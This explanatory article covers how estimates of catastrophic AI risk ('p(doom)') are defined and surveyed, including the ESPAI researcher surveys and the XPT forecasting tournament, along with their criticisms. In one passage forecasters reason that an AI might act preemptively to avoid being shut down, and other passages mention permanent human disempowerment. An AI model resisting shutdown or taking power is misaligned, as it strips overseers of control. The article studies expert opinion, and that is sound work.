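# Expert and public estimates of catastrophic AI risk and their use to justify international action

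## What does a probability of AI catastrophe measure?

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is someone's judgment of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a very large disaster, up to and including human extinction. Surveys have collected estimates from AI researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public, and the heads of AI companies have given their own in interviews. The estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the probability below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it at 99.9% or higher over the next hundred years. Campaigners and politicians cite figures from this range when they call on governments to act together, so it matters which outcome each figure refers to.

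The informal name for such a number is p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler probably coined it in 2009, in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong. He was a sceptic and wanted to know why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. The term remained shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning well. Journalists picked it up in 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public.

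The probability of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), has no agreed definition. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take the term to refer typically to human extinction within the 21st century. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people who want to reduce the risk to stop using the term, because one speaker may mean death within five to ten years, another death within 80 to 200 years, and a third death shortly after somebody builds a superintelligence. These could have very different probabilities. An estimate has a definite meaning only if it specifies the outcome, its cause, the date by which it must happen, and any condition it assumes.

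### A degree of belief

A probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a figure from 0 to 100% for how strongly a person expects the event. An insurer can count past fires to put the yearly chance of a house fire at 0.3%, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are none to count. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% expects doom about as strongly as they would expect to draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red. As *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, they do not mean that doom has followed in 20% of similar cases.

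Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary, because they can be checked for consistency and against outcomes. It is inconsistent to think extinction is more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, since extinction would include those deaths. If a forecaster has given hundreds of events a 20% chance and about a fifth of them happened, she is well calibrated, and her next 20% forecast deserves some trust.

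That check does not work for the end of the world, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Survival would not test them much either. Someone who puts the risk at 5% today gives humanity a 95% chance of surviving, so a flourishing world in 2100 would not show that she was wrong.

Researchers who collect these estimates are fairly open about their limits. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The research group AI Impacts runs the main survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's lead author calls the answers rough estimates and says she would often rather they prompt closer study than have anyone act on the exact figures. She also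 defends asking for them, arguing that a government deciding whether to hurry or regulate a technology already acts on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever decides.

### From fifty deaths to extinction

The mildest outcome in common use is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people, as a single airliner crash could, or does $100 billion in damage. This definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on one wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

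Saeri and colleagues set a much higher threshold for deaths. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The study defines "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The death threshold is 20,000 times the earlier one of 50, but the financial threshold is the same. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025, and a cyberattack that cost five times as much would meet both definitions without killing anyone. The study's severity scale, published by MIT FutureTech, also puts global democratic collapse and total surveillance at the top level, and experts had to apply the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms listed at the same level may not be equally severe, and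 suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The next threshold is the loss of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, measured against the population at the start of that period. Today that would be over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this threshold in LEAP, and used a near-identical one in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which forecasters argued with one another for months. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history would meet it: the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also define "catastrophic" as affecting about 10% of the world's population, but give the 1918 influenza as an example. That pandemic killed 50 to 100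 million people out of somewhat under two billion, well short of the forecasters' threshold.

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if survivors could rebuild afterwards, and existential if humanity would never regain its potential, whether or not many people died. ESPAI's main question is about existential risk. AI Impacts asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a world where nearly everyone survives but AI systems permanently hold all the power. It is unclear how much of a respondent's estimate is for extinction itself. AI Impacts has some evidence that the share is low, since a number of respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments.

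At the far end stands literal extinction, for which the XPT's organisers chose a world population below 5,000.

One person can give a different probability for each of these outcomes without contradicting herself, and the outcomes do not fall into a neat order. The figures below are an imaginary respondent's answers.

| Outcome caused by AI before 2100 | Her answer | What she has in mind |
|---|---|---|
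| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 80% | A software failure that brings down a power grid, among much else |
| More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 40% | Mostly financial damage, with few deaths |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 8% | Extinction (3%), or an engineered pandemic from which the survivors recover (5%) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% | Extinction (3%), or a lasting loss of control without mass death (7%) |
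| Literal extinction | 3% | Everyone, or nearly everyone, dies |

A newspaper could correctly report her estimate of the chance of an AI disaster as either 80% or 3%. She gives extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity, although the first sounds worse. These estimates are consistent because disempowerment need not kill anybody.

### By when?

A longer period leaves more time for something to go wrong, so an estimate can only stay level or rise as its time horizon lengthens. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median answers of about thirty AI experts in the tournament. Their median probabilities for the death of more than 10% of humanity were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. For extinction by the same dates, they were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. The largest of these six figures is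 600 times the smallest, though practically the same people gave all six.

To compare estimates with different horizons, one can convert them into a yearly rate. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years unharmed is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the total probability is whatever remains:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *P* is 5% and *n* is 75 years, from 2026 to 2100, *r* is about 0.07% a year, or roughly one chance in 1,500. Dividing *P* by *n* gives nearly the same answer when *P* is small, but too low a rate when *P* is large. If *P* is 50% over the same period, *r* is about 0.9% a year, while division gives 0.7%.

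The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few respondents seem to believe. At a constant rate, the XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 would have implied about 0.3% by 2030, but they gave 0.02%, about fifteen times less. Their medians imply a risk of roughly 0.003% a year up to 2030, 0.05% a year from then to 2050, and 0.04% a year for the rest of the century. These rates are only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions may not fit together exactly. The pattern makes sense if the danger comes from AI systems that did not exist in 2022. The risk would then be close to zero before they arrive, and might fall again if humanity learns to live with them. A yearly rate is useful for comparing AI with other hazards, but it is not an estimate of next year's risk.

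Some questions have no time limit. AI Impacts, for example, asks one version of its extinction question with a limit of 100 years and another with none. Anyone who gives 5% for the next 100 years must give at least 5% for all time, which is one reason AI Impacts describes the median view as "at least" 5%.

### Causes and conditions

Whether AI "caused" a catastrophe depends on how the question is worded, for example when a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus or a general starts a nuclear war on a computer's bad advice. Grey and Segerie sort the causes into misuse, where people use AI to do harm; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend; and systemic risk, where harm results from interactions among many systems and institutions. One version of the ESPAI question counts anything that "future AI advances" cause, while another counts only disasters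 that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which would seem to exclude the terrorist. Growiec and Prettner model only an AI takeover, and note that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk.

Even when a question is carefully worded, respondents differ on which catastrophes they attribute to AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about catastrophes from AI and catastrophes from any source, some forecasters replied that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people who expect the same future could therefore report different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

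A conditional forecast is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. The assumption is usually that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Someone might think that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, that it would then have a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that there is no danger otherwise. Her p(doom) is then 10% overall and 20% conditional on AGI. Both figures reflect the same belief, but if AGI arrives, only the 20% still applies.

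After the XPT, its organisers ran a follow-up survey that asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. Hadshar notes that the follow-up question did not define extinction, so a little of the change may come from the wording. Still, people can disagree about p(doom) largely because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

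A p(doom) also depends on what people do about the danger, another condition that often goes unstated and may matter more for policy. Some people who give an estimate assume a serious effort to prevent disaster, while others mean the risk if everyone carries on as now. Saeri and colleagues therefore asked for every estimate twice, once under business as usual and once with pragmatic safety measures. An estimate that assumes successful regulation is of little use for judging how dangerous it would be to go without it.

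### Whose answers, and how they become one number

ESPAI goes to people who have published at leading AI venues, most of whom do not work on safety. Safety specialists have thought about the question longest, though many chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters are skilled with probabilities, but they built their records mostly on short-term political and economic questions, and there is little evidence that the skill carries over to AI or to the distant future. Executives know their own systems well and have a commercial interest in how others see those systems. Most members of the public have neither technical knowledge nor practice in forecasting, but they would bear the consequences.

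The word "expert" can cover people from quite different fields. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, and 157 economists and staff of policy think tanks.

Researchers summarize the answers in different ways. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few very high ones can raise it a lot. The "share giving at least 10%" is the percentage of respondents whose estimate was 10% or higher. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%, the mean is 17.6%, and the share giving at least 10% is 40%.

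All three are percentages, so readers easily mix them up. ESPAI's best-known result, a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, means that at least half of the researchers who answered put the chance at 5% or more, not that 5% of them are worried.

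## What do large surveys of AI researchers find?

Surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic risk go back more than a decade. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, which they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some people at the time expected dangerous superintelligent AI within a few decades, while others dismissed the subject as science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed. They asked when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, how soon superintelligence would follow, and what risks the experts saw. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached that level.

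The result of such a questionnaire depends on which groups are chosen. ESPAI instead selects people by where they have published. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) followed in October 2025. That month, Grace answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' FAQ and said the 2024 results were coming soon. They do not seem to have appeared since, so the latest published answers are three years old.

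### How the survey reaches people

In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and invited everyone whose address it could find. It found 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

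The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" because Grace did not want people's views about risk to affect whether they took part. The email did include some of the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. The team also paid respondents $50 to complete the survey, which took about 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot, the group offered this payment had responded at a much higher rate than the group offered nothing.

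Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the researchers compare answers to different wordings of the same question. Nearly everyone got two questions that mentioned extinction. In one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which differed in the cause or the time limit.

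### The answers in 2023

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

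About one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, and high answers like these pull the means well above the medians.

Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from loss of control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about the same outcomes from AI advances in general gave 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause those outcomes, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the versions were assigned at random, and the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same pattern had appeared in 2022. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine.

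Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% attributed those concerns to misunderstandings of AI research, either almost entirely or to a large extent.

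The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These declines are a little surprising, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and researchers now expected powerful AI much sooner. The year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Answers to the two questions about extinction or disempowerment asked in both surveys hardly changed. Those questions have no time limit, so expecting AI sooner need not raise the answers.

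Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. They were more divided about the speed of progress. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but the two results are a poor measure of how far, because the ESPAI question was about optimism and had no option to stop.

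### The 85% who did not answer

More than 15,000 people with working email addresses did not reply. If they are less worried about AI than those who answered, the medians are too high, a problem known as non-response bias. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for work. She guessed that other busy people would do the same, leaving the survey to junior researchers eager to give their views.

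Mitchell was partly right. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who had answered with 589 who had not, and found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But citation count made almost no difference to the answers. Among highly cited respondents, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience mattered a bit more, with the share falling to 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field. Researchers in Asia were also less likely than average to respond, which probably lowered the survey's overall risk estimates. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, while the medians for Europe and North America were both 5%.

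Mitchell also complained that the survey leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. The four venues added in 2023 made little difference to the results, but none of them specialises in ethics.

Grace's main defence is that if people alarmed about AI had been especially likely to take the survey, removing them should lower the result. AI Impacts therefore looked only at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal. Only about a tenth of respondents called it a particular interest, so safety specialists cannot have been more than a small part of the sample.

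The check helps less with people like Dietterich, who stay away because they object to the exercise. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. However, about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and its third page mentions extinction. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Twelve did, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. The team had sent tens of thousands of invitations, so twelve replies are too few to establish much.

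Most of the researchers invited did not respond, so the median estimate of 5% is uncertain. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. That nine-point difference is quite possible, since it is about as large as the one between all respondents and those with 20 years in their field. It is much safer to conclude that many researchers take the danger seriously, because about 1,000 of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and that would be true even if every non-respondent had answered zero.

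### Objections to the questions

Dietterich objected that the wording required respondents to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Only the "extremely bad" question in the table includes that assumption. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment produced higher means without it, so it cannot explain the headline result.

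Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. That fairly describes the basic question, but the loss-of-control version includes a mechanism, though a loose one, and respondents gave a higher probability when answering it.

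Dietterich also doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. The result for people who had hardly thought about the subject shows that enthusiasts did not inflate the median, but it also weakens the survey, because some of the answers behind the median are guesses by people who have at most discussed the question casually. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

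Grace accepts that the answers are often inconsistent. She collects them partly because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The answers can disprove that claim even if the respondents are poor forecasters. She also doubts that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller, though an experiment with example odds of rare events might suggest it, because someone who believes the risk is minuscule and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1.

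Another criticism is that only a few people answered the extinction questions. This criticism was stronger in 2022, when 149 people answered the basic version and 162 answered the one about loss of control. AI Impacts replies that a randomly chosen subset is still an unbiased sample of all respondents, and the 2023 results support this. The two questions received 1,321 and 661 answers respectively that year, yet both medians were unchanged and neither mean had moved by much more than a percentage point.

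The survey's funding has also drawn suspicion. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and Scientific American traced other support for AI Impacts to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI resent the movement's influence over the field's agenda. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The team also registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised data, which would make manipulated results easier to detect. Funders may still influence which questions get asked.

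Grace concedes most to the criticism that the question lumps extinction together with disempowerment. She chose the broad wording to include any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity. She admits that it can mislead once people shorten it to "risk of extinction", especially since the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. Headlines in January 2024 shortened it to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

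### What other surveys of researchers add

Other surveys have found both lower and higher levels of concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, in which NeurIPS and ICML authors assigned probabilities to the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, less than half of ESPAI's figure from a very similar population. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. However, the 327 respondents made up about 5% of the target population, and agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible does not imply any particular probability.

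O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject the practice of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its framing reveals little about how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers with papers on a preprint server to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. In answer to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

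The 3% and the 5% do not conflict, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Someone can worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and still give extinction a 5% chance. ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities. When they rated eleven scenarios for the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

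The 3% also depends on how one sorts the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, more than any single category. The true total may be lower, because some answers fell into several categories and not all of them were about catastrophe. The survey shows what is on researchers' minds better than it shows how many of them fear a loss of control.

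The doubts about ESPAI's sample apply somewhat more strongly to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the share of invitees whose answers went into the analysis. Respondents were not paid, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection.

Other surveys suggest that AI researchers as a group are neither frightened nor complacent. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% of them as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers' concerns also varied with their beliefs about AGI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' data, 5% of the researchers who considered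 AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

### Asking different people

Who is surveyed can change the result more than any of the wording differences within ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from ESPAI's basic one. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the AI authors. Part of the gap may arise because the audience chose among ranges, read an added remark about "unimpeded" development, and answered more than two years later. But people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are also unlikely to be representative of any wider population.

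Leaders in AI safety and existential risk fall in between. In February 2026, 59 of them answered a survey before an invitation-only meeting and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI authors, and nine gave 70% or more.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
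| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, no cause named | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders have probably thought about the question far longer than most AI authors. But many of them chose their work because they were already worried, and the organisers then chose them for the meeting, so their higher figure is not necessarily better informed. Their estimates also don't all refer to the same outcome. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but did not think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad.

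Their question also differs from ESPAI's because it does not mention AI. Respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could raise the estimate, so the 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk, although most of the comments were about AI. The 2100 deadline could lower the estimate relative to ESPAI's, since ESPAI's basic question has no deadline.

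## Why do superforecasters and AI experts disagree, and who has been more accurate?

Nobody paid the respondents to these surveys for accuracy or asked them to defend their answers to someone who disagreed. Forecasting tournaments can include both payment for accuracy and debate between participants who disagree. In a typical tournament, people give probabilities for events no more than a year or two away, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators identified the superforecasters this way.

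Human extinction does not suit this format. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around both problems with the XPT, which it opened three months later.

### How the tournament worked

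The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. A little over half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Ezra Karger, an economist and the Institute's research director, described the design in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

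Participants first gave their forecasts and reasons in private. The organisers then put them into separate teams of superforecasters and experts and asked them to revise. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of shorter-run ones. Together they wrote more than five million words of explanation.

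For the short-run questions, the organisers set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she really believes. A simple example is a penalty equal to the square of the distance between her forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected penalty is

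*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody. Even if the bonus were paid promptly, this scoring rule would be a weak incentive at such low probabilities, because someone who believes the chance of extinction is 0.4% but reports 3% raises their expected penalty by less than 0.001, on a scale that goes up to 1.

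For the long-run questions, the organisers therefore asked participants for their own beliefs, without payment, and also rewarded them for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. This method, called reciprocal or "intersubjective" scoring, is based on the idea that someone who expects a group to reason well has to reason well herself to predict its answer. Karger and his collaborators had tested it on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. It is unknown whether this result holds for questions about 2100.

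There were also prizes for persuasion. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

### What the two groups expected

Hadshar reports the medians below, which are based on participants' own final beliefs. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure is higher by a factor of |
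|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts for 2100 differ more on extinction when compared as a ratio, but more on catastrophe when compared in percentage points (10 points, against less than three for extinction). Karger thinks ratios matter more when someone multiplies the probability by the harm the disaster would do, and percentage points matter more when the aim is to bring the risk below a fixed level, such as 5%. For both outcomes, the ratio shrinks as the forecasts look further ahead, a hint that the groups disagree partly about timing.

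The superforecasters gave low estimates but did not dismiss the risk from AI. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

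Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural, non-human causes at about 0.004%, which suggests that people who study disasters are not simply gloomier about all of them. Such events have left a long physical record, so the forecasters could start from a base rate, meaning the frequency of past cases, which they lacked for AI. However, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so a general sense of how fragile the world is probably affects the answers.

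In their written summaries, the teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it could kill everyone, and whether people would stop it. Forecasters with low estimates wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They also expected governments to keep AI out of critical systems. Forecasters with high estimates answered that handing such systems to AI would be too efficient to resist, that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it might act preemptively to avoid being shut down.

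The two groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its effects. The organisers defined advanced AI by a long list of capabilities. The median superforecaster expected it by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. But the experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 2% or 3%.

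### Why so few people changed their minds

In the first, private stage, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, doesn't put much weight on even this movement and called the overall result "minimal convergence of beliefs".

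Some of the fall in the experts' median may have come from dropouts rather than persuasion. About 51% of the experts left during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger believes that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much, and that the final figures are close to what a full group would have given.

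In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation for why months of argument did not bring participants closer together. People may look for confirmation of what they already think instead of weighing evidence impartially, especially when they won't be proved wrong in their lifetimes. In support, they report that those most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

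The second observation fits that account well. The first can be read more charitably, because someone who thinks the danger comes from AI systems that do not exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The pattern therefore does not show whether the worried participants were avoiding embarrassment or following their own theory.

In the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants also attributed the disagreement to slow written discussion. One recalled that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on such a complicated subject, and kept wanting to set up a call.

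According to the report's figures, quoted in the same discussion, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only about thirty of the experts specialised in AI. The expert median therefore partly reflects how the organisers recruited, which was through academic labs, companies, think tanks and their own professional networks. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. But the sample may also have missed the most worried specialists, because they were too busy trying to reduce the risk to spend months forecasting it. Three superforecasters told Karger that they were declining to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, which would leave the remaining superforecasters slightly more worried than superforecasters in general.

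Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's answers, gives only weak support to the lower estimates. Participants who scored better did tend to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below that of the superforecasters as a whole, but this top fifth was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants with low estimates would have found it easier to predict the answers of a group whose estimates were also low.

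### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a single topic. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two other experts. To recruit the 11 concerned participants, the Institute asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism to recommend experts who could argue the case for concern well. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and heard from outside specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

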